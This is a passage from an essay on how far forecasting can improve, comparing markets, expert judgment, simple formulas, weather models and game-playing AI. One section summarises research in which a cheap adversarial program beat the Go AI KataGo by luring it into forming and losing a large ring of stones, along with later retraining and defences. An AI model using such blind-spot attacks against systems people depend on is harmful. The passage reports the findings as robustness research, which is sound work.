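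His evidence is a study he co-wrote, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sports games and films. The markets' advantage was surprisingly small. For professional football, the study found that the Las Vegas betting market's lead was only 3%.

In his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans instead of levelling off near them. He objects that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Even so, going from the simple model to the market improved predictions half as much as learning how good the two teams were. For films, the simple model already included how many screens a film would open on and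 how often people were searching for it.

Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams, so they repeated the football analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing one. The two betting markets had typical errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, still barely better than the 13.5 points for a model that used win-loss records. Alexander is unconvinced, because geopolitical questions are clearly easier to predict than sports. Prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points on sports, while Metaculus Pros beat it by 0.13 on their questions.

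This comparison shows that sports are a poor guide to geopolitics, but it doesn't show how much room is left. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros scored about 0.12. They would get that score if the true chances were all 14% or 86% and they knew them exactly, or if the floor were 0.09 and their forecasts were typically off by 17 percentage points. The 2010 study has the same limitation. A market that barely beats a simple model may be close to the floor, or the market and the model may lack the same information.

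Alexander also tried to estimate how well the best possible AI could forecast. He used a scale on which Metaculus Pros score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He assumed that this AI would improve on top humans by as much as some earlier advance had improved on what came before it. He then estimated the average probability it would give to events that a prediction market has at 50% and that do happen. The last column below converts his estimates to Brier scores, assuming the AI is well calibrated. The market scores 0.25 on these questions.

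| Earlier advance | Ceiling | Average probability | AI's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

A gain of 4 points, which Alexander admits may sound disappointing, is larger than the average makes it look. If a well-calibrated AI says 64% half the time and 36% the other half, then among the events that happen, it will have given 64% to 64% of them and 36% to the rest, for an average of 54%. Its forecasts would differ from the market's 50% by 14 points. For the 62% in the last row, the difference would be about 24 points.

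These figures are guesses, as Alexander says, and he relied on AI for some of the arithmetic. There is no particular reason to expect the next improvement in forecasting to be as large as an earlier one, and the chess comparison is better evidence about chess than about forecasting. The estimates still make the disagreement more precise. An improvement of 0.02 on the market's most uncertain questions might fit Reeves's "slightly superhuman", while 0.06 probably would not.

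The coming results may not settle the question as clearly as Alexander hopes. If AI systems beat the best human teams by a wide margin, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. If the systems stop improving, the reason could be irreducible error, but it could also be that they read the same news as humans, or that the training methods have reached their limits.

### Predicting children's lives

Nobody can observe the floor on forecasting error directly, because each election or war happens only once. Researchers have looked for it in other fields by giving many teams the same data, rerunning events in a simulation, and searching in hindsight for the best possible forecast. Because the main studies compare models with outcomes or with other models, they can suggest how high a floor is, but not how close human experts are to it.

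The largest attempt of the first kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which has many co-authors, including Narayanan. The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The 160 teams received data from birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job.

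The best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, and the best model had an R² of 0.19. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, so 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. With an R² of 0.19, the model's typical error was only about 10% smaller than if it had predicted the average for everyone.

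R² is useful here because raw scores can make a model look better than it is when an event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Someone who gave every family a 6% chance of eviction would get a Brier score of 0.056, which looks excellent, without knowing anything about any particular family. But R² is hard to compare between outcomes with very different rates.

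The teams' errors depended much more on the family than on the prediction method, which suggests that the data lacked something important about those families. To find out what, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted.

Some of the causes arose too late to be included in the data. The father of a girl given the pseudonym Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades fell. A boy named Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75 in a term when he took his online classes in the basement and often played video games instead. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

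In other cases, the information existed but the survey had not recorded it. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

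A teacher or grandparent might have foreseen Lola's success, though probably not the death of Bella's father. The challenge didn't test such people, so it can't show whether they would have beaten the models. The low score also doesn't show how much error was unavoidable, even with the data the teams had. The teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert cut the data to 1,000 features and considered only pairs of them, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. So some of the error may be learning error, which data on more children would reduce.

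### Rerunning events on a simulated Twitter

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by simulating the same event many times. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) did this for the spread of posts on Twitter.

The researchers first tried to predict how often people would repost links on the real Twitter network, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. The model used information about the content and the person posting it, but not about how the post had done so far. Its best R² was 0.48, on the tweets with the most complete data. The poster's past success alone predicted reposts almost as well as all the other information combined, which suggested that adding more information would not help much.

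They then built an artificial network of 7 million users, where each post had a known tendency to spread. They simulated 8 billion cascades, repeating each combination of user and post 1,000 times. Any variation between the repeats was pure chance, so even a perfect forecaster could not have predicted it.

When all posts were equally infectious, predictions made with perfect knowledge reached an R² of about 0.93 under conditions resembling the real Twitter. When infectiousness varied by just 15% between posts, the limit fell to 0.60, because the more infectious posts had less predictable results. In one set of simulations with equally infectious posts, raising the error in estimates of infectiousness from 20% to 30% also lowered R², from 0.8 to below 0.6.

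This is better evidence of a real floor than the Fragile Families result, since the simulation rules out missing data and poor methods. However, the figures come from a simplified network, and small changes in its settings lowered the limit from 0.93 to 0.60. Martin and colleagues also required every prediction to be made before the post began to spread. They note that predictions made after watching the first reposts are usually much better. Geopolitical forecasters, similarly, can normally update their forecasts as events unfold.

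### How far ahead the weather is predictable

Reeves's comparison with next month's weather relies on a limit that meteorologists have started to question. In the 1960s, researchers found that errors in a simulated atmosphere doubled about every five days. At that rate, a small error in measuring today's weather would grow about sevenfold in two weeks, and two weeks became the accepted limit for detailed forecasts.

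Forecasters had room to improve well within that limit. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a model that learned from past weather instead of simulating the physics. It forecast up to ten days ahead and beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures. Meteorologists had been improving the conventional systems for decades, so long expert effort is poor evidence that a field's predictions are as accurate as they can be. The comparison was with a physics simulation, though, not with a person's judgment.

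Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to study weather prediction beyond two weeks. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly made small changes to the starting conditions to bring GraphCast's forecasts closer to the weather that followed. These changes were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. A set of 61 forecasts with longer adjustments remained useful for 27.5 days.

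If those starting conditions were closer to the truth, better measurements could roughly double the range of weather forecasts. But the conditions may instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

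In their next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting conditions. A separate adjustment for each day reduced it by 87%. With this much freedom, a model may be fitting the chance details of one past period, which would not help it predict another. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their earlier result is evidence of a longer forecasting limit.

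The researchers also tried accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. On a standard measure of the upper atmosphere, GraphCast's improvement from the starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. This makes it more plausible that part of the gain is real, although the two models may share some faults. Finding these starting conditions still required knowing the later weather, and nobody has yet found a way to identify them in time for a real forecast.

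## Simple formulas against expert judgment

Researchers can check whether experts predict a person's future better than a simple formula does. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons. Professionals predicted, for example, whether psychiatric patients would recover or prisoners would reoffend. A formula made the same predictions from recorded facts about the same people, and researchers scored both against what happened. The formula won or tied every time, though many psychologists had expected clinicians to beat it easily.

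Later studies mostly had similar results. William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 of them from medicine, psychology and other fields, and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%, depending on the counting method. In roughly half, neither had a clear lead. Meehl's own summary favored formulas slightly more. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he put clinicians' wins at no more than 5% of studies.

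Many of these formulas had an advantage over the experts because researchers had fitted them to the outcomes of past cases. But a formula can beat experts without this advantage.

### A formula that copies the expert

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) built formulas to imitate the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell which of 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced the ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test the formulas.

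Of the 29 formulas, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they copied. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Even formulas built from a tenth of the cases beat the psychologists on the remaining cases 72% of the time, so the advantage did not come from testing the formulas on the same patients used to build them. The result varied between hospitals, and at one of the seven the typical psychologist was clearly better than the formula.

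Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, which adds random error, while a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. But a weighted sum also loses any insight that it can't express, such as the meaning of an unusual combination of scores. Goldberg compared the two effects with these equations:

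formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the sums leave unexplained, so a high C means the psychologist has useful insight that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

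The average values were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C, so the formula's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The typical psychologist was slightly less accurate, losing 0.07 by applying the weighted sum inconsistently and regaining a little under 0.05 by noticing things the formula missed.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, which was better than most of the formulas that copied individual psychologists. A formula that copied this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random errors. An earlier formula that simply added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others had a correlation of 0.44, higher than both the averaged ratings and the best individual psychologist (0.39).

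### Equal and random weights

Goldberg's result could mean that experts know how much weight each fact deserves but apply that knowledge unevenly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this idea. Dawes and a colleague put the facts in five datasets on a common scale and kept only the direction of each one, so that good grades still counted in a student's favour. They then chose the size of the weights at random, 10,000 times per dataset, and also tried equal weights. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome. The last column covers formulas fitted to known outcomes and tested on other cases.

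| What people predicted | People | Formulas copying them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judged in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judged in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
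| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the weights copied from people, and equal weights beat both in all five datasets. The judges' sense of how much each fact mattered apparently added little. It was enough to know which facts to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and then to add them up the same way every time.

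The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank cases similarly. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first one double has a correlation of 0.8 with a score that counts the second one double. Dawes estimates that fitted weights also need 15 to 20 cases per fact to reliably beat equal weights. Fitted weights won easily on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per score, but did slightly worse than equal weights on the Illinois data, which had only nine students per fact.

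Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and recording information but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived. A formula based on the features they had recorded did, though it depended on the doctors' ability to read a biopsy.

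Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas that copied them were right 72% of the time. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine officers did better. It isn't clear that anyone would have picked that ratio before seeing which firms failed.

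Even the formulas that beat experts were often poor predictors. When Dawes promoted a formula for admitting graduate students, a dean objected that its correlation with later success was only 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variation instead of 4%, and asked why anyone thought the other 84% was predictable. The same question about irreducible error came up later with the Fragile Families results.

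### The broken-leg objection

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for trusting the expert. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula.

Experts gain from such knowledge only if they can tell real broken legs from details that don't matter. For example, an expert might reverse a formula's yes-or-no answer in 100 cases. In 20 of them she has spotted a real broken leg, and the formula is wrong. The other 80 are ordinary cases, in which the formula is right 70% of the time. She gets 44 cases right, 20 because she spotted a broken leg and 24 by luck, while the formula alone would have got 56.

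Striking details make this mistake more likely. Dawes points out that people remember the one person who defied a formula better than they remember statistics about hundreds of others. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the available information included an interview, even though an interview is where one might expect them to discover broken legs.

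*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites mixed evidence from other fields on whether departing from recommendations or guidelines improves decisions. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. Doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat mostly did so without a measurable reason in the patient's condition. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

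### When outcomes are missing

The Oregon figures in Dawes's table probably understate how accurate the admissions committee's judgment was. Professors could rate only students the committee had admitted, and it had already rejected the applicants it considered weak. Dawes also had comparable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

Researchers use the term "selective-labels problem" for cases where the expert's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The problem is especially serious for bail. A judge decides whether to release or jail a defendant before trial, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. If the judge jails someone who an algorithm predicts would be safe to release, nobody finds out which prediction was right. The judge may have seen something in court that is missing from the data, so researchers can't assume that jailed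 defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by using differences between judges. Courts assign many cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented three crimes. Now suppose an algorithm chooses which ten of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail instead. Their outcomes are all known because they were released. If six of the ten committed crimes, the algorithm would have prevented twice as many crimes as the strict judge by jailing the same number of people.

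The study also simulated letting a machine-learning model make the decisions. Crime, which in this study includes failing to appear in court, fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less certain than the direct comparison between judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges jailed and has to estimate what they would have done.

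Judges may also have aims besides preventing crime in general, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities, and could look inaccurate just because they pursue those aims. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These other aims are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

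### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that the judges could not consult. Angelova and colleagues directly tested the broken-leg objection by studying a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. They compared the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) among the defendants each judge released with an estimate of the rate if the algorithm had released the same share. Fixing the share matters because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict it equally well.

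On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. The estimates depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but the results were similar under several alternative assumptions.

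The researchers then ran a modern version of Goldberg's experiment. They trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The less accurate judges did worse than the model that copied them, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, while the best judges did better than the model that copied them. This suggests that the best judges used relevant information that was not in the data. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

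The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, describes judges who treat the same kind of case differently from day to day.

Some experts can therefore recognise exceptional cases like the broken leg, and with an algorithm's help they can beat the algorithm alone. These experts are hard to identify in advance. The best judges were similar to the others in experience and political affiliation, and the only notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

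### Untrained people against court software

In one prominent study, people with no expertise seemed to predict reoffending about as well as an algorithm. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They gave short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online. These people correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only two facts, age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018), did about as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

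The two-fact formula's performance fits the older research, in which simple formulas often did as well as complicated ones. The human result was more surprising, and Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Each description contained only five facts, all relevant, and participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, whereas judges often never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released.

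Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, some of whom received no feedback. They also asked participants to predict arrests for violent crimes. Only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 48% for a crime of any kind. For people with feedback, the table includes only the last ten of their 50 predictions, made after they'd had time to learn.

| Prediction | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
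|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The first row confirms Dressel and Farid's finding. In the second row, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they expected too much violence, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, a 2026 article, describes the same tendency outside the laboratory, where people wrongly assume that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again. But COMPAS's score of 89% was no better than the score from predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence.

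A better test is whether each side can rank people by risk. Lin and colleagues tested this using records of 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom later returned to prison. They gave some participants ten additional facts, on topics such as employment and drug use. When participants received no feedback, the half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 74% for an established risk checklist and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model.

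The statistical model improved with the extra facts, but the participants failed to use them and ranked people about as well as they had with the short descriptions. According to Scientific American, researchers from the earlier study contested these results. None of the participants in either experiment was a judge, although Lin and colleagues cite other studies in which algorithms also beat judges and correctional officers.

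People came closest to the algorithms when a few facts, such as age and past arrests, provided most of the useful information. Anyone can combine two or three facts fairly well, so a formula's consistency gives it little advantage then. This may be one reason so many of the 136 studies ended in a tie.

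## Games, where skill can be measured exactly

A Go player predicts which move is most likely to lead to a win, and every game ends with a result that both sides accept. Players can also restart from the same position as often as they like, so researchers can collect enough games to separate skill from luck. In studies of judges, by contrast, researchers have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

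### The Elo scale

Games also put people and machines on one scale. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual rating system for chess, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A is rated 400 points above B, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so A should take about 91 points from 100 games. The expected score is about 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.99 with an 800-point lead. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a rating difference from a match result.

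### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The Go programs built by the AI company DeepMind are the best-known test of the imitation limit. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, whose first network learned to imitate people from 30 million positions in games played online. It predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the moves it had played in games it won. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Both networks had the same design and the same training on human games, so the improvement came from learning from results.

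The full program combined these networks with a search through possible continuations and another network that estimated who would win. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Within the program, the network that copied people worked better than the stronger one for suggesting which moves to explore, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

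*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started with only the rules and at first played at random. For every move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually led to a better choice than its neural network's first guess. Training then moved the network's guesses towards the search's choices, and its estimates of who would win towards the actual result. The network was therefore learning to imitate AlphaGo Zero's own search, which became stronger as the network improved.

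AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games:

| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
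| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught program played better and was beating it within 24 hours of training.

The second row is equivalent to a Brier score, so the self-taught network was also better at forecasting the winner. One sentence in the paper's manuscript mistakenly states the reverse. The comparison is a little unfair to the other network, which learned from amateur games and was trained with little weight on predicting the winner.

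A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185. The previous best program, AlphaGo Master, was rated 4,858 and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used almost the same method but had started from human games, which gave it no lasting advantage. A lead of 327 points implies an expected score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11.

DeepMind then applied the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero took less than 24 hours to go from random play to a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

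### A network that learned from a chess engine

A model can also outperform people by imitating something that already does. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took ten million online chess games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to reproduce these estimates, about 15 billion in all, which make up the ChessBench dataset. To choose a move, the model scores each legal option once and plays the best, without exploring how the opponent might reply.

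In fast games against people on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, it was rated only 2299, while the version of Stockfish it had learned from was rated 2713. By Elo's formula, Stockfish would score about 92% of the points in games against the model.

The model was stronger than nearly all humans but much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which fits the imitation limit. Ruoss and colleagues think training by imitation is unlikely to produce a model much better than its teacher. The chess models in *Transcendence* beat their teachers by avoiding the scattered blunders of weak players, but Stockfish probably makes too few such blunders for avoiding them to help much.

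The model's rating is almost 600 points higher against people than against programs, so its rating is hard to interpret without knowing who its opponents were. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs keep playing, and that programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

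### Chance and hidden information

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, and neither game involves chance. Forecasters face both missing information and chance, so card games and war games are closer to forecasting.

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus, which learned by playing against copies of itself, had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Professionals consider this a high rate, but luck matters so much in poker that the standard error was about half as large as the result, even after a statistical correction for lucky cards. A player can therefore be clearly better than the best humans, yet the advantage can be hard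 to see in a few hundred hands.

In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, players also negotiate private deals, which they can break. Self-play is less useful here, because a program that has practised only with itself may not learn what human allies expect. Meta's program Cicero, announced in 2022, learned from human games and messages as well as by planning ahead. It played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, with more than twice the average score of its opponents. This showed that Cicero was a strong player, but not that it was better than the best humans.

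Stratego resembles chess, except that players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces. A player's 40 pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. DeepNash ranked third on the online platform Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

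*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game Stratego series between a program called Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, whom another veteran calls the best Stratego player ever. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, knew it would not adapt to him, and was paid extra for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

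Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, and it has a network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program uses this network to generate many plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options under each one, and shifts towards the moves that do best on average. Forecasters do something similar when they weigh a decision across several possible explanations for what they see.

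*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) describes a program that beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, an online real-time strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. The program had trained for seven days on four graphics chips.

The table converts match scores to Elo differences.

| Game | Program | Opponent | Result | Program's score | Implied lead |
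|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo Master | Top professionals | 60–0 | 100% | No upper limit |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15–1, 4 draws | 85% | 301 |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' program | A top-two player | 189–67 | 74% | 180 |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' program | The other top-two player | 32–18 | 64% | 100 |

Machines still lead in games with hidden information, but their lead looks smaller. This doesn't necessarily mean that the programs are less skilled. Sokota and colleagues note that good Stratego players have to randomise their play, so weaker players win more often than they would in chess. The last result is also uncertain, because a player with an even chance in each game would win at least 32 out of 50 about 3% of the time.

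### A weak program that beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves worked. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

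An AI trained to attack the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities per move, the attacker won 72%. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to most amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and capturing the whole ring, a danger that people easily learn to see. Human experts can use the same strategy without a computer.

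No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, so the attacker should have the highest rating, but amateurs beat the attacker. A rating measures how a player does against its usual opponents, and KataGo trained mostly by playing itself.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, which stopped the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then retrained the attacker against a version from December 2023. The retrained attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that it won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536. At that higher setting, a different attacker won 56% of games against a stronger version from May 2024.

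Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence of their own, alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81% of games when the defender considered 512 possibilities per move. That fell to 4% when the defender considered 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training* on the project's website. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either. The defences stopped known attacks and made some new ones less effective, but a newly trained attacker could still beat KataGo.

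The main lesson for prediction is that a system with an excellent average can still make terrible errors on unusual cases. These errors matter more when someone is looking for those cases. A trader may well look for questions that a forecasting bot gets wrong, but a weather model has no such opponent.

### Are games a special case?

Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because it rewards speed. Search, which benefits from speed, also contributes a great deal in Go. Without it, the Elo rating of the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the earlier AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

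Fast calculation during the game explains only part of the strength of game-playing programs. The ChessBench model plays at grandmaster level against people without looking ahead at all, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman when it examines only 64 possibilities per move. Both programs seem to judge positions very well, although they needed an enormous amount of calculation beforehand to learn how.

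A stronger version of the argument is that games provide unlimited feedback, because programs can practise millions of times under fixed rules and learn each result at once. The forecasting models trained on outcomes had at most tens of thousands of questions, and nobody can rerun an election. Ataraxos does not weaken this argument, because Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

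The hidden-information results suggest that machines can excel even when they can't see everything or when chance plays a part. Beating experts at such games also may not take a huge budget, since Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train.

It is also easier to improve at winning games than at predicting the world, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. Small advantages add up over a long game, so a player with modestly better judgment can win a match 100–0. Small advantages in forecasting don't add up this way in a Brier score, and irreducible error limits how far the score can fall.

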